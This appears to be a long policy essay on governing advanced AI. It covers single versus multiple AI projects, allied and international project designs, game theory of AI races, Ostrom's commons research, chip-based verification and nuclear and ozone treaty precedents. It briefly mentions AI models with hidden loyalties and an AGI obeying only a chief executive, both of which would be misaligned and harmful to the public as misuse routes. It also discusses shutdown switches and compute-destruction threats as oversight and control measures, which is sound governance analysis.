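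The government could instead require every company to have strict security, or provide that security itself. Some critics doubt this would work, because a thief only needs to succeed against the company with the weakest security.

### A single point of capture

The main argument against merging AI projects is that whoever gained control of the single project would control all the most advanced AI in the West. Rival companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers to a competitor that does, whereas a single project could keep its best systems for itself and leave everyone else behind. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect a hidden loyalty in its models. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than any of five companies.

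Rules could reduce these dangers, for example by requiring the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But the project would provide access only while the rule lasted, whereas companies competing for customers have to sell it. Forethought had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

A merger could also leave fewer methods in use. If the project's leaders chose the wrong way to make AI safe, no competitor would be trying another. Some critics compare this with fusion research, where they think one reactor design got most of the government funding and left too little for the alternatives, although better magnets may explain recent progress just as well. But a single project can try several methods at once. The Manhattan Project built both uranium and plutonium bombs, and pursued several ways of enriching uranium in parallel.

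Forethought concludes, with little confidence, that a merger would probably do more harm than good. The conclusion depends partly on Forethought's estimate that the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 per cent. Someone who put that chance at 50 per cent could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour a merger, if they thought it would give the project time to be careful.

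Forethought also rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government worried about national security can use defence contracts without taking over the developers.

Whether there is one AI project or several may matter less than how well either arrangement is run. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with several companies that would finish and sell them. Companies could instead stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

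### Bringing in allies

Foreign partners might provide some of the checks that a national project lacks. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. He expects a single training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Allies would share the cost and contribute things the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

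His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help pay for an American-led project and receive access according to how much they contribute. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining private and national projects. It would not need to ban them, because chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else, until it moved on to the next generation. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but replies that rising costs are already concentrating power. So far, though, rising costs have not reduced the field to one project.

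Belfield ranks the partnership above a private or a national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and several depend on how much say the allies would have. He expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the allies, who could object or leave.

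Other countries' threat to leave would be serious while the project still needed their chips and machines. The threat would weaken once the United States had all the chips it needed, especially because the computers would be on American soil under American guard.

Belfield also hopes that rivals would find a joint project less frightening. The American government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and even from the vice-president, but a leader planning a surprise attack with a shared AI would need several governments to keep the plan secret. The partners could also show outsiders edited records of their training runs. But the partnership would exclude China and try to keep the best chips from it, and China might consider an alliance with advanced AI more dangerous than one country that had it.

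### Checks inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized American project safer, without taking a position on whether to create one. Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. Technical teams would have to show the board that a model was safe before training it, using it inside the project, or giving it access to more systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

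Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. One team would audit the project's safety work and another would estimate the risk of catastrophe. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous while a representative argued their case.

Hastings-Woodhouse's model for appointments is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If approving an AI model required four votes out of five, the president's party could not approve a dangerous one alone.

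These rules protect better against accidents than against capture. The board would decide whether a model was safe to train or use, but the government would decide what to use it for, so a president could turn a well-tested, obedient AI against political opponents without asking the board. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits the board's authority, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and treats the wider problem of concentrated power as outside her scope. She does want the project to plan for emergency shutdowns or military intervention in case its own members attempt a coup, but those plans would be little help if the coup's leader commanded the military.

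### The example of Intelsat

Governments have shared control of a strategic technology before. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the network alone, but shared it because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and feared that the telephone company AT&T would create a monopoly serving only rich countries.

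Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the network. The United States started with 60.1 per cent, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. However, 14 kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. On some matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block a decision for ever. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

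Governments agreed on all this within two years, partly because they put off the permanent rules. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after cables and rival satellites had taken much of its business.

It is encouraging that the strongest member gave up its majority as promised. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and with it America's bargaining power. If a shared AI project instead gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, it would need its partners less when they renegotiated, and Forethought leaves open whether anyone could then enforce the agreement.

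AI also has far more military uses than communications satellites, so governments will be less willing to share it. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a project with many member countries might fail to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. US allies do have one source of leverage that they lacked in 1964. The United States could launch satellites without them, but it still needs them for the most advanced chips.

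### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought recommended several features for an AGI project, assuming that the project might become a world government. If it did, its voting rules would matter far more than those of a satellite company.

| Feature | Reason |
|---|---|
| Governments lead the project | Company boards have no experience of governing political power, and an AGI might obey only the chief executive |
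| Several governments take part | If one became authoritarian, the others could resist |
| The members are democracies | The United States would probably refuse to give every country a say, and authoritarian members might make tyranny more likely |
| The arrangement is interim | People will understand the problem better later and could use AI to help design permanent rules |
| Votes are fixed and weighted | Under one person, one vote, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Under one country, one vote, small states would have too much |
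| Outsiders receive benefits and guarantees | They would otherwise have more reason to steal the models or attack |

The features can conflict. If votes are fixed while populations change, a country's share could eventually bear little relation to its size.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the advice into a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The interim rules would end five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Countries that didn't join but also stopped this training would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the AI and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The treaty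 would exclude all other countries from trade in AI.

The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other founders would together own 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be allocated by ownership share, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

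The other founders' consent could turn out to be the only real check on the United States. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all 23 per cent, and non-members' shares also carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, or about 78 per cent. It would still need the consent of five of the other eight founders for a major decision, so any four of them could block it.

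The project would keep half its computing power outside the United States and give all the founders access to switches that could shut down the data centres. It would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that no country could take one for itself. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would give the allies a say in only a few decisions because a project that Washington controlled from day to day would be more acceptable to Americans and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. The treaty's author tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, a more favorable view than Forethought took in 2024, when it had doubts about a merger. But the author still lists concentrated power among the main reasons for hesitation.

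The most obvious objection is that most people's countries would have little or no vote. The nine founders have roughly 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and votes, but poor ones could afford few. Forethought calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only alternative to one country deciding everything. Developing countries began to oppose similar weighted voting rules in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*.

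Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters much more than moving from there to eight billion, because the first change multiplies the number by a hundred million and the second by only 80. This is a reasonable point about the variety of values that would have some influence, but that variety would not protect an excluded country whose interests clash with those of every member, and which would have only the project's promises to rely on.

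### Seizing the companies or leaving them alone

Both plans assume that governments can be trusted with more control than companies have now, or at least that partners can restrain them. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the US government should use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying for them. He objects that a handful of owners hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. Some of their own researchers say AI might kill everyone, and outsiders cannot see enough to know whether the danger is real or a claim meant to impress investors. Ackerman sees this as a fight over sovereignty that the people must win.

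That law would be a weak basis for confiscation. Belfield describes it as mainly a power to make companies fill government orders first, and expects strong legal resistance to any seizure without payment. The American constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Even a lawful seizure would not necessarily put the public in charge. Ackerman objects that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, but confiscation could give the security state direct control of their technology.

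Adam Thierer takes the opposite position in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects both to outright ownership and to milder forms, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies. He also cites reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer sees a market as a process of discovery in which many firms try different ideas and customers find out which work. Officials who owned the firms would have to choose the winners themselves. He would address AI's problems with general regulations and broad taxes.

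Thierer's argument is persuasive for ordinary products, because companies can learn from each other's failures. It is less persuasive for a model that could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails, and competition does not make companies reveal what they know about such a risk. General regulation could force them to disclose it, so his position is compatible with strict safety rules as long as they apply to everyone.

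A government could own AI companies without merging them into a single project. For example, it could take a half stake in each of five companies and leave each with its own laboratory and methods. The companies would still learn from one another's mistakes, but they would be a poor check on the government because all five boards would answer to it as a shareholder.

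## How rules can hold without a ruler

Companies and states deal with one another for years, and each can base its next move on what the others did last. Premise 3 of the argument for a single authority instead relies on a simple game with only one round. The premise is that only putting somebody in charge, by merging, buying or seizing the AI companies, can stop a multipolar trap, because no competitor can safely hold back while the others are free to hurry.

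### The same game without an end

In the earlier example, the two developers get 3 points each if both are careful and 1 each if both are fast, while one that is fast alone gets 5. Suppose they play repeatedly with no fixed end, and both use a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. Each is careful until either one goes fast, and then goes fast in every round after that.

Later rounds count for less than the present one, partly because people are impatient and partly because the competition might end. Suppose a point in the next round is worth δ to a developer now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. Permanent restraint brings 3 points every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). A breach brings 5 points at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as a breach when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.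 Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, derives the same threshold for a game with slightly different payoffs.

The threshold rises if the other developer is slow to notice cheating. A cheat who collects 5 points a round for three rounds before retaliation starts will be deterred only if δ³ is at least 0.5.

| Rounds of gain before the retaliation | Weight on the next round needed for restraint |
|---|---|
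| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

In the repeated game, the rivals punish a breach themselves by ending their own restraint. This penalty works better the sooner they see the breach, so an inspectorate helps enforce the rules even if it can only report what it finds.

Grim trigger is harsh, since the punisher loses 2 points a round forever too. It also works badly when there are mistakes. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in one round out of 20, cooperation will last about 20 rounds on average even if nobody cheats. Milder punishments work only if the players are more patient. Slantchev shows that one round of retaliation is never enough in his game and that two rounds require a weight of about 0.62. Both results also hold for the two developers.

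Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to go fast in every round, going fast is still the best reply. Restraint also fails if both know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a breach in the final round, so both go fast in it. Since they will go fast then anyway, a breach in the round before carries no penalty either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

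### When one breach wins the contest

The threat of punishment deters a developer only if it expects others will still be able to punish it. Suppose a developer that goes fast alone has a chance w of winning the whole contest in that round, after which it collects 5 points in every round and nobody can retaliate. Restraint now pays only if δ(1 − w) is at least 0.5. A developer that gives the next round a weight of δ = 0.9 will hold back if its chance of winning is 40 per cent, but not if it is 50 per cent. Once w reaches one half, no amount of patience makes restraint pay. If victory is worth more than 5 points a round, restraint stops paying at a lower chance of winning.

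So far, companies have repeatedly taken the lead in AI and lost it within months, so a developer that broke an agreement today could expect its rivals to respond. An intelligence explosion might change that, because a few months of secret work could then produce a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody knows how likely this is, but it depends on how long a breach needs to become decisive and how long the others need to notice and respond. If a secret project needs a year and inspectors find it in a month, the chance that it succeeds before others can respond is close to zero. If it needs only a few weeks, the developers are nearly back in the one-round game, where rivals have no chance to retaliate.

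Expecting a decisive round can be as harmful as reaching one, because developers who believe the contest will end next year have little reason to fear retaliation the year after. An agreement is therefore easier to start while breaking it would gain little, although governments may also feel less need for one then.

If developers fear the technology enough, they can hold back even when the threat of later punishment wouldn't deter them. Enough fear turns the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each developer prefers to hold back as long as the others do, so they need assurance that the others will hold back more than they need a penalty.

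A penalty could also take effect at the moment of the breach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI-derived weapons to strike first. It might place valuable resources with third parties and forfeit them if it broke its word, build weapons that physically cannot deliver a first strike, or set up a system that destroys or locks important American assets if it detects a first strike. In the small game, a deposit worth more than 2 points would remove the temptation. If a breach would win control of the world, the deposit would have to be enormous, and the winner might be able to take it back by force. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes these ideas as exploratory, says the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and expresses doubt that it should.

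### What Ostrom found

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin illustrated the trap with a pasture open to all. Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage, so the herders add animals until they ruin the grass. Hardin saw state control and private property as the two ways out. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, and found that many of their users had made their own rules and kept them for generations. This work won her a share of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

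Some of Ostrom's best evidence comes from Nepal, where the government built canals with concrete and steel and farmers built theirs from mud, stone and trees. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) reported that land at the far end of 97 farmer-owned systems had a cropping intensity of 237 per cent, against 182 per cent in 21 government systems. (At 100 per cent, all the land is fully used for one season.) Even after adjustment for the size of the system, the slope of the land and other differences, less water reached the far end of government systems. The farmers had rules about who maintained the canal and who got the water, and they watched one another.

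Ostrom also tested the trap in a laboratory with Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight players chose how many tokens to put into a shared resource. Together they would have earned the most by putting in 36 tokens, but standard theory predicted that they would put in 64. Players who could not communicate put in more than 64. When players could talk face to face, they usually agreed on a lower total and kept to it, although nobody could enforce the agreement. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the possible maximum after paying the fines.

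An imposed rule can protect a shared resource less well than discussion among the people who use it. In a similar experiment in Colombia, some villagers discussed how much to take from an imaginary forest, while others faced an official limit with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the official limit took more than those who talked.

No single rule explained the successes, so Ostrom looked for broader features that lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked. She arrived at eight "design principles". A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported them.

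### From villages to states

The villagers who share a forest may number only a few hundred, and they know one another. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asked which of the principles still apply to worldwide resources and to the risks of new technologies.

| Ostrom's principle | Does it carry over? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Draw clear boundaries around the resource and its users | No | A global problem has no outsiders |
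| Fit the rules to the conditions | Possibly | Enforcing any rule worldwide is hard |
| Let most users help make the rules | Yes | Those who gain and those who lose are different people |
| Make monitors answer to the users | Yes | The biggest users have reason to underreport |
| Start with small penalties and increase them | Yes | Few bodies can punish across borders |
| Provide cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes | The parties share no political system |
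| Let users make their own rules, in several layers | Yes | Local groups may push costs onto others |

Ostrom was cautious about the largest problems. *Revisiting the Commons* points out that treaties need each government's consent, which lets some hold out for special privileges, and that if people ruin the planet, they have nowhere else to go. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more hopeful, because the logic of the problem is similar at local and global scales.

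AI is more like a village than the climate is, because its rules would cover fewer parties. Billions of people burn fuel, but Belfield expects rules for the most advanced AI to concern only five to ten companies. Penalties may be much harder to design for AI. A farmer who takes too much water once does little harm, so the others can start with a small fine and see whether he improves. That approach fails if the first serious breach of an AI rule leaves no chance to respond. Farmers also keep needing their neighbours, whereas a state with sufficiently advanced AI might stop needing anyone.

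Defenders of premise 3 can also reply that the Nepalese farmers had no ruler over their canal but lived in a country with police and courts. One of Ostrom's principles is that the government recognizes the users' right to make rules, and Ostrom and colleagues acknowledge that local institutions can rarely cope with civil or international war. Her cases refute the claim that a central authority must run whatever people share, but they do not show that armed states can manage without an authority above them. Only agreements between states can provide evidence of that.

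### Promises that depend on other promises

Someone willing to hold back may still refuse to do so first. A conditional commitment avoids this problem because it binds each signatory only if enough others sign. Suppose the two developers can sign an enforceable contract to hold back that takes effect only when both have signed. If both sign, each gets 3. If either refuses, both go fast and get 1, as they would have anyway. Signing can never leave a developer worse off, so neither needs to trust that the other will sign.

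Choosing the threshold is harder with more players. If ten developers agree that a contract will take effect once eight have signed, two can stay out and race against eight careful rivals. Everyone would like to be one of those two, so the signatures may come slowly. A threshold of ten prevents this, but it lets any one developer block the contract or demand concessions for joining. Treaties often use a threshold somewhere in between. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications by parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals concerned.

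In 2026, Anthropic set similar conditions for a slowdown. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted several well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the idea to employees, who would promise to walk away from their work if at least N people at every leading laboratory signed the same statement. Because the condition covers every laboratory, none would lose its staff while its rivals kept theirs.

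If a promise binds people only when enough others make it too, no one has to go first, but something still has to make them keep it. An employee who has pledged to strike on that condition can still go to work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could bind themselves with smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Agents running AI companies might then commit not to build systems above a certain capability without safeguards, so long as the others did the same. But depending on the design, an agent's owner might escape the commitment by shutting the agent down, and an agent that misunderstood its owner could commit to something the owner didn't intend.

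### Checks built into chips

States that cannot trust one another's promises need to see what the others are doing. The supply of AI hardware makes this easier. Belfield notes that each sensitive nuclear good under international export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), so checks on them could exclude phones and ordinary computers.

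Knowing where the chips are is not enough because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one. Belfield describes one way around this, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

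Suppose a developer secretly uses 2 per cent of its registered chips for a forbidden run, and the auditor challenges 100 at random every day. The chance that none of those 100 is being used for the run is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The auditor would probably notice on the first day and almost certainly within a week. But the auditor would never challenge chips that a smuggler had kept off the register, so the method also needs a reliable count of all chips.

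A server can check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. The US Congress has been considering such checks in the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling chips to China. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that representatives of the chip designer Nvidia had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing. On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require certain foreign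 cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

The details of inspection rules determine how long a cheat can go unnoticed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, observes that a March version of the bill allowed "periodic" inspections and did not require surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound. The American measures also help the United States watch other countries without letting anyone monitor American data centres, so they could not support an agreement that binds both sides.

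*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. The mechanism would verify that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing military or commercial secrets, and could also enforce those rules. The parties could update the rules as the technology changed. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report that found such hardware possible in principle but perhaps several years away.

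### Who could misuse the chips

A chip that can enforce a treaty can enforce other orders too. The same proposal includes operating licences, under which a chip would need permission to keep working. A government that controlled the licences could shut down a rival's data centres during a trade dispute, or a critic's servers at home. The manufacturer could leave a backdoor, and a country importing the chips would struggle to prove there wasn't one. Chips that reported in detail on their users could also become a surveillance tool.

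Making the rules permanent at the factory would prevent later abuse, but would leave them out of date within a few years. Alternatively, several parties could share control. If five governments each held a key and changing the rules required four keys, no single government could rewrite them, and any two could block a change.

The default when governments disagree matters a great deal. Two governments can protect a cheat if chips keep running unless four vote to stop them, but two can halt the world's advanced AI if chips need four votes to keep running. Buterin's plan for weekly approvals is a stricter version of the second design. Chips that only report their location give far less power to whoever controls them.

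### Five tests for a central authority

Chips, inspectors and treaties can all support either an agreement among equals or something close to a ruler. Five questions help to tell which it is:

- How wide are the body's powers?
- How many members must consent to its decisions?
- Can members leave?
- Do its powers expire?
- Who watches whom?

Whether a body is a central authority depends on the answers to the questions about consent and leaving. The answers to the other three help show how dangerous the body would be if it went wrong.

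Three attempts to control dangerous technologies took very different approaches. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put nuclear energy under an international authority. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| Test | Baruch Plan | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
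|---|---|---|---|
| **Powers** | Owning or managing all dangerous nuclear work and licensing the rest | Checking that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them | Limiting the production and use of listed chemicals |
| **Consent** | States would join by treaty, but none could veto a punishment | States join by choice, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto sanctions | States join by choice, but a two-thirds vote can tighten existing limits for all |
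| **Leaving** | Baruch's speech mentions no way out | Three months' notice, if a state's supreme interests are at risk | One year's notice, after an initial four years |
| **Expiry** | No end date | 25 years at first, but members made the treaty permanent in 1995 | No end date, but experts review the controls at least every four years |
| **Watching** | The authority inspects everyone, and the speech names nobody to inspect it | Inspectors watch mainly the states without nuclear weapons | Governments report on themselves, and scientists measure the air |

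### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan comes closest to a central authority on every test. Bernard Baruch presented it to a United Nations commission in June 1946, and Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. The authority would have controlled uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, and only it could have researched atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in nuclear knowledge so that it could recognize misuse. He included some limits, such as spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world and having the authority interfere as little as possible with the rest of each country's economy.

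He argued that the authority needed such wide powers because there would be little time to respond to a breach. He estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That would leave too little time for a debate in which the guilty state could veto its own punishment. The faster a breach can succeed, the stronger the argument for a body that can act without first getting states' approval. Owning the dangerous plants would also make the authority's inspections simpler, because anyone else operating one would be breaking the rules.

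The two sides could not agree on who should give something up first. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). Critics objected in a later United Nations debate that the Soviet proposal had no effective means of enforcement. The commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss (1946) in the *New York Herald Tribune*. Gromyko still objected to losing the veto, and the plan went no further.

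The Baruch Plan's failure does not prove that a weaker plan would have succeeded. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, may not have thought any agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

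The treaty that states eventually accepted, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires much less. Its inspectors own no reactors and cannot punish anyone. They can report a breach to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against an ally. Members can also leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Inspectors can also miss what they have no right to look for. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the sites it had declared. States later agreed to a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each country chooses whether to accept it.

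Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and more than half a century later the number was nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build a bomb. But its history shows that an inspectorate with limited powers can last for decades without growing into a world government.

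The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members unequally. The five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals, and they promise only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. They accept some inspections voluntarily, while the other members must accept them. An AI treaty on the same model would let the leading powers monitor other countries without accepting the same limits themselves.

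### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol applies to every member, although poorer countries got more time and a fund to help them pay. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets a large majority speed up the removal of a listed chemical, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. On this one subject the members come close to being a central authority. Their power is limited because adding a new chemical requires each country's ratification, and a country that objects can leave.

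The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. This discourages members from leaving, and it made joining attractive to countries that might otherwise have waited. Every member of the United Nations has now joined. The members had an easier task than AI developers would, because companies found substitutes for most uses of the chemicals and making more refrigerants gave no country a military advantage.

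Detection was slow when somebody did cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell. The ozone layer could withstand a delay of about six years, but if a breach of an AI agreement went undetected for that long, the violator would have time to develop several generations of new models.

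## Agreements between governments over computing power

The largest AI data centres use so much electricity that a government would struggle to hide one from a rival. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) relies on this when it proposes that the United States and China end the AI race by monitoring each other's chips, without putting anyone in charge of both.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents its plan as a story that runs to 2040, and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between two governments delays superintelligence by a decade. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030.

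### Finding and watching the chips

Scott Alexander wrote parts of the plan and defended it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would order the few companies that design or make AI chips, such as Nvidia, Huawei and TSMC, to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to check that the companies complied.

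The governments would then look for the chips that people already own. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of them. The chips would go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country's auditors could install equipment that shows what the other country's chips are doing. Alexander expects this equipment to be ready within a year or two of work starting, and he has recommended grants to organizations developing it. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo put the initial cost at less than $10 billion.

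*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives this timetable some independent support. It concludes that governments could verify limits on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need simple monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data centre that could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. According to the paper, some other AI activities would probably be harder to verify.

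If 1.5 per cent of chips were unaccounted for, a country with 2 million advanced chips could hide 30,000 of them. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with that many chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, but a much more efficient way of training AI would shorten that.

### A ceiling that rises

Existing companies would keep training and selling AI, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. People everywhere could use the resulting AIs. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts, until researchers knew how to make more capable AI safely. The plan allows this pause to last indefinitely.

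Its supporters still worry about moving too slowly, because the deal might collapse first. Alexander points to New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. Chips and training methods would also keep improving until a few scattered computers could train a dangerous AI, and inspectors would have little hope of finding them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. That is equivalent to a constant risk of a little over 6 per cent a year.

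The race could also restart if two countries' economies grew at different rates, as in Alexander's example. The governments would therefore confine AI-driven industry to zones that all of them monitor and limit growth to one doubling a year.

### The power to destroy each other's computing

An agreement that lasted ten years would leave the world with far more chips than it had at the start. Kokotajlo warns that if the agreement then collapsed, the new race might begin with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster than the old one. He therefore wants a collapse to trigger the destruction of every data centre built since the agreement began.

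Under the plan, each of the two governments could destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

A threat to destroy each other's AI chips works best if both sides would lose about the same amount. Suppose the American and Chinese economies each produce 100 units, and that 60 of the American units depend on AI chips but only 30 of the Chinese. If both countries' chips were destroyed, the United States would produce 40 and China 70. A Chinese government that cared mainly about overtaking the United States might therefore carry out the threat even if nobody had broken the deal. These figures are invented, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the same worry.

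This critic also points out that no signal would show a rival was about to start an intelligence explosion as clearly as radar shows a missile launch. Experts would have to judge from research records, and they would probably disagree. A government might wait too long or destroy a large part of two economies over a false alarm.

### How the plan would spread power

Kokotajlo wants each country to regulate its own companies while other countries check what it is doing, rather than a single global regulator. Companies would have to publish how they train their AIs, including the values they try to give them, much as food labels list ingredients. He expects that without secret methods or an intelligence explosion, companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders and compete to sell similar AIs.

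Such a deal would block one of the main routes to concentrated power, in which a leading developer keeps its best AI and its methods to itself. Outsiders who could read the training records would also be more likely to find a hidden loyalty in an AI. Kokotajlo thinks this gives Americans a domestic reason to want the deal. He argues that a president cannot do much to political opponents with nuclear weapons but could use superintelligence to end American democracy.

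Other countries would get less power than this suggests. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He calls including them a nice gesture but not strictly necessary.

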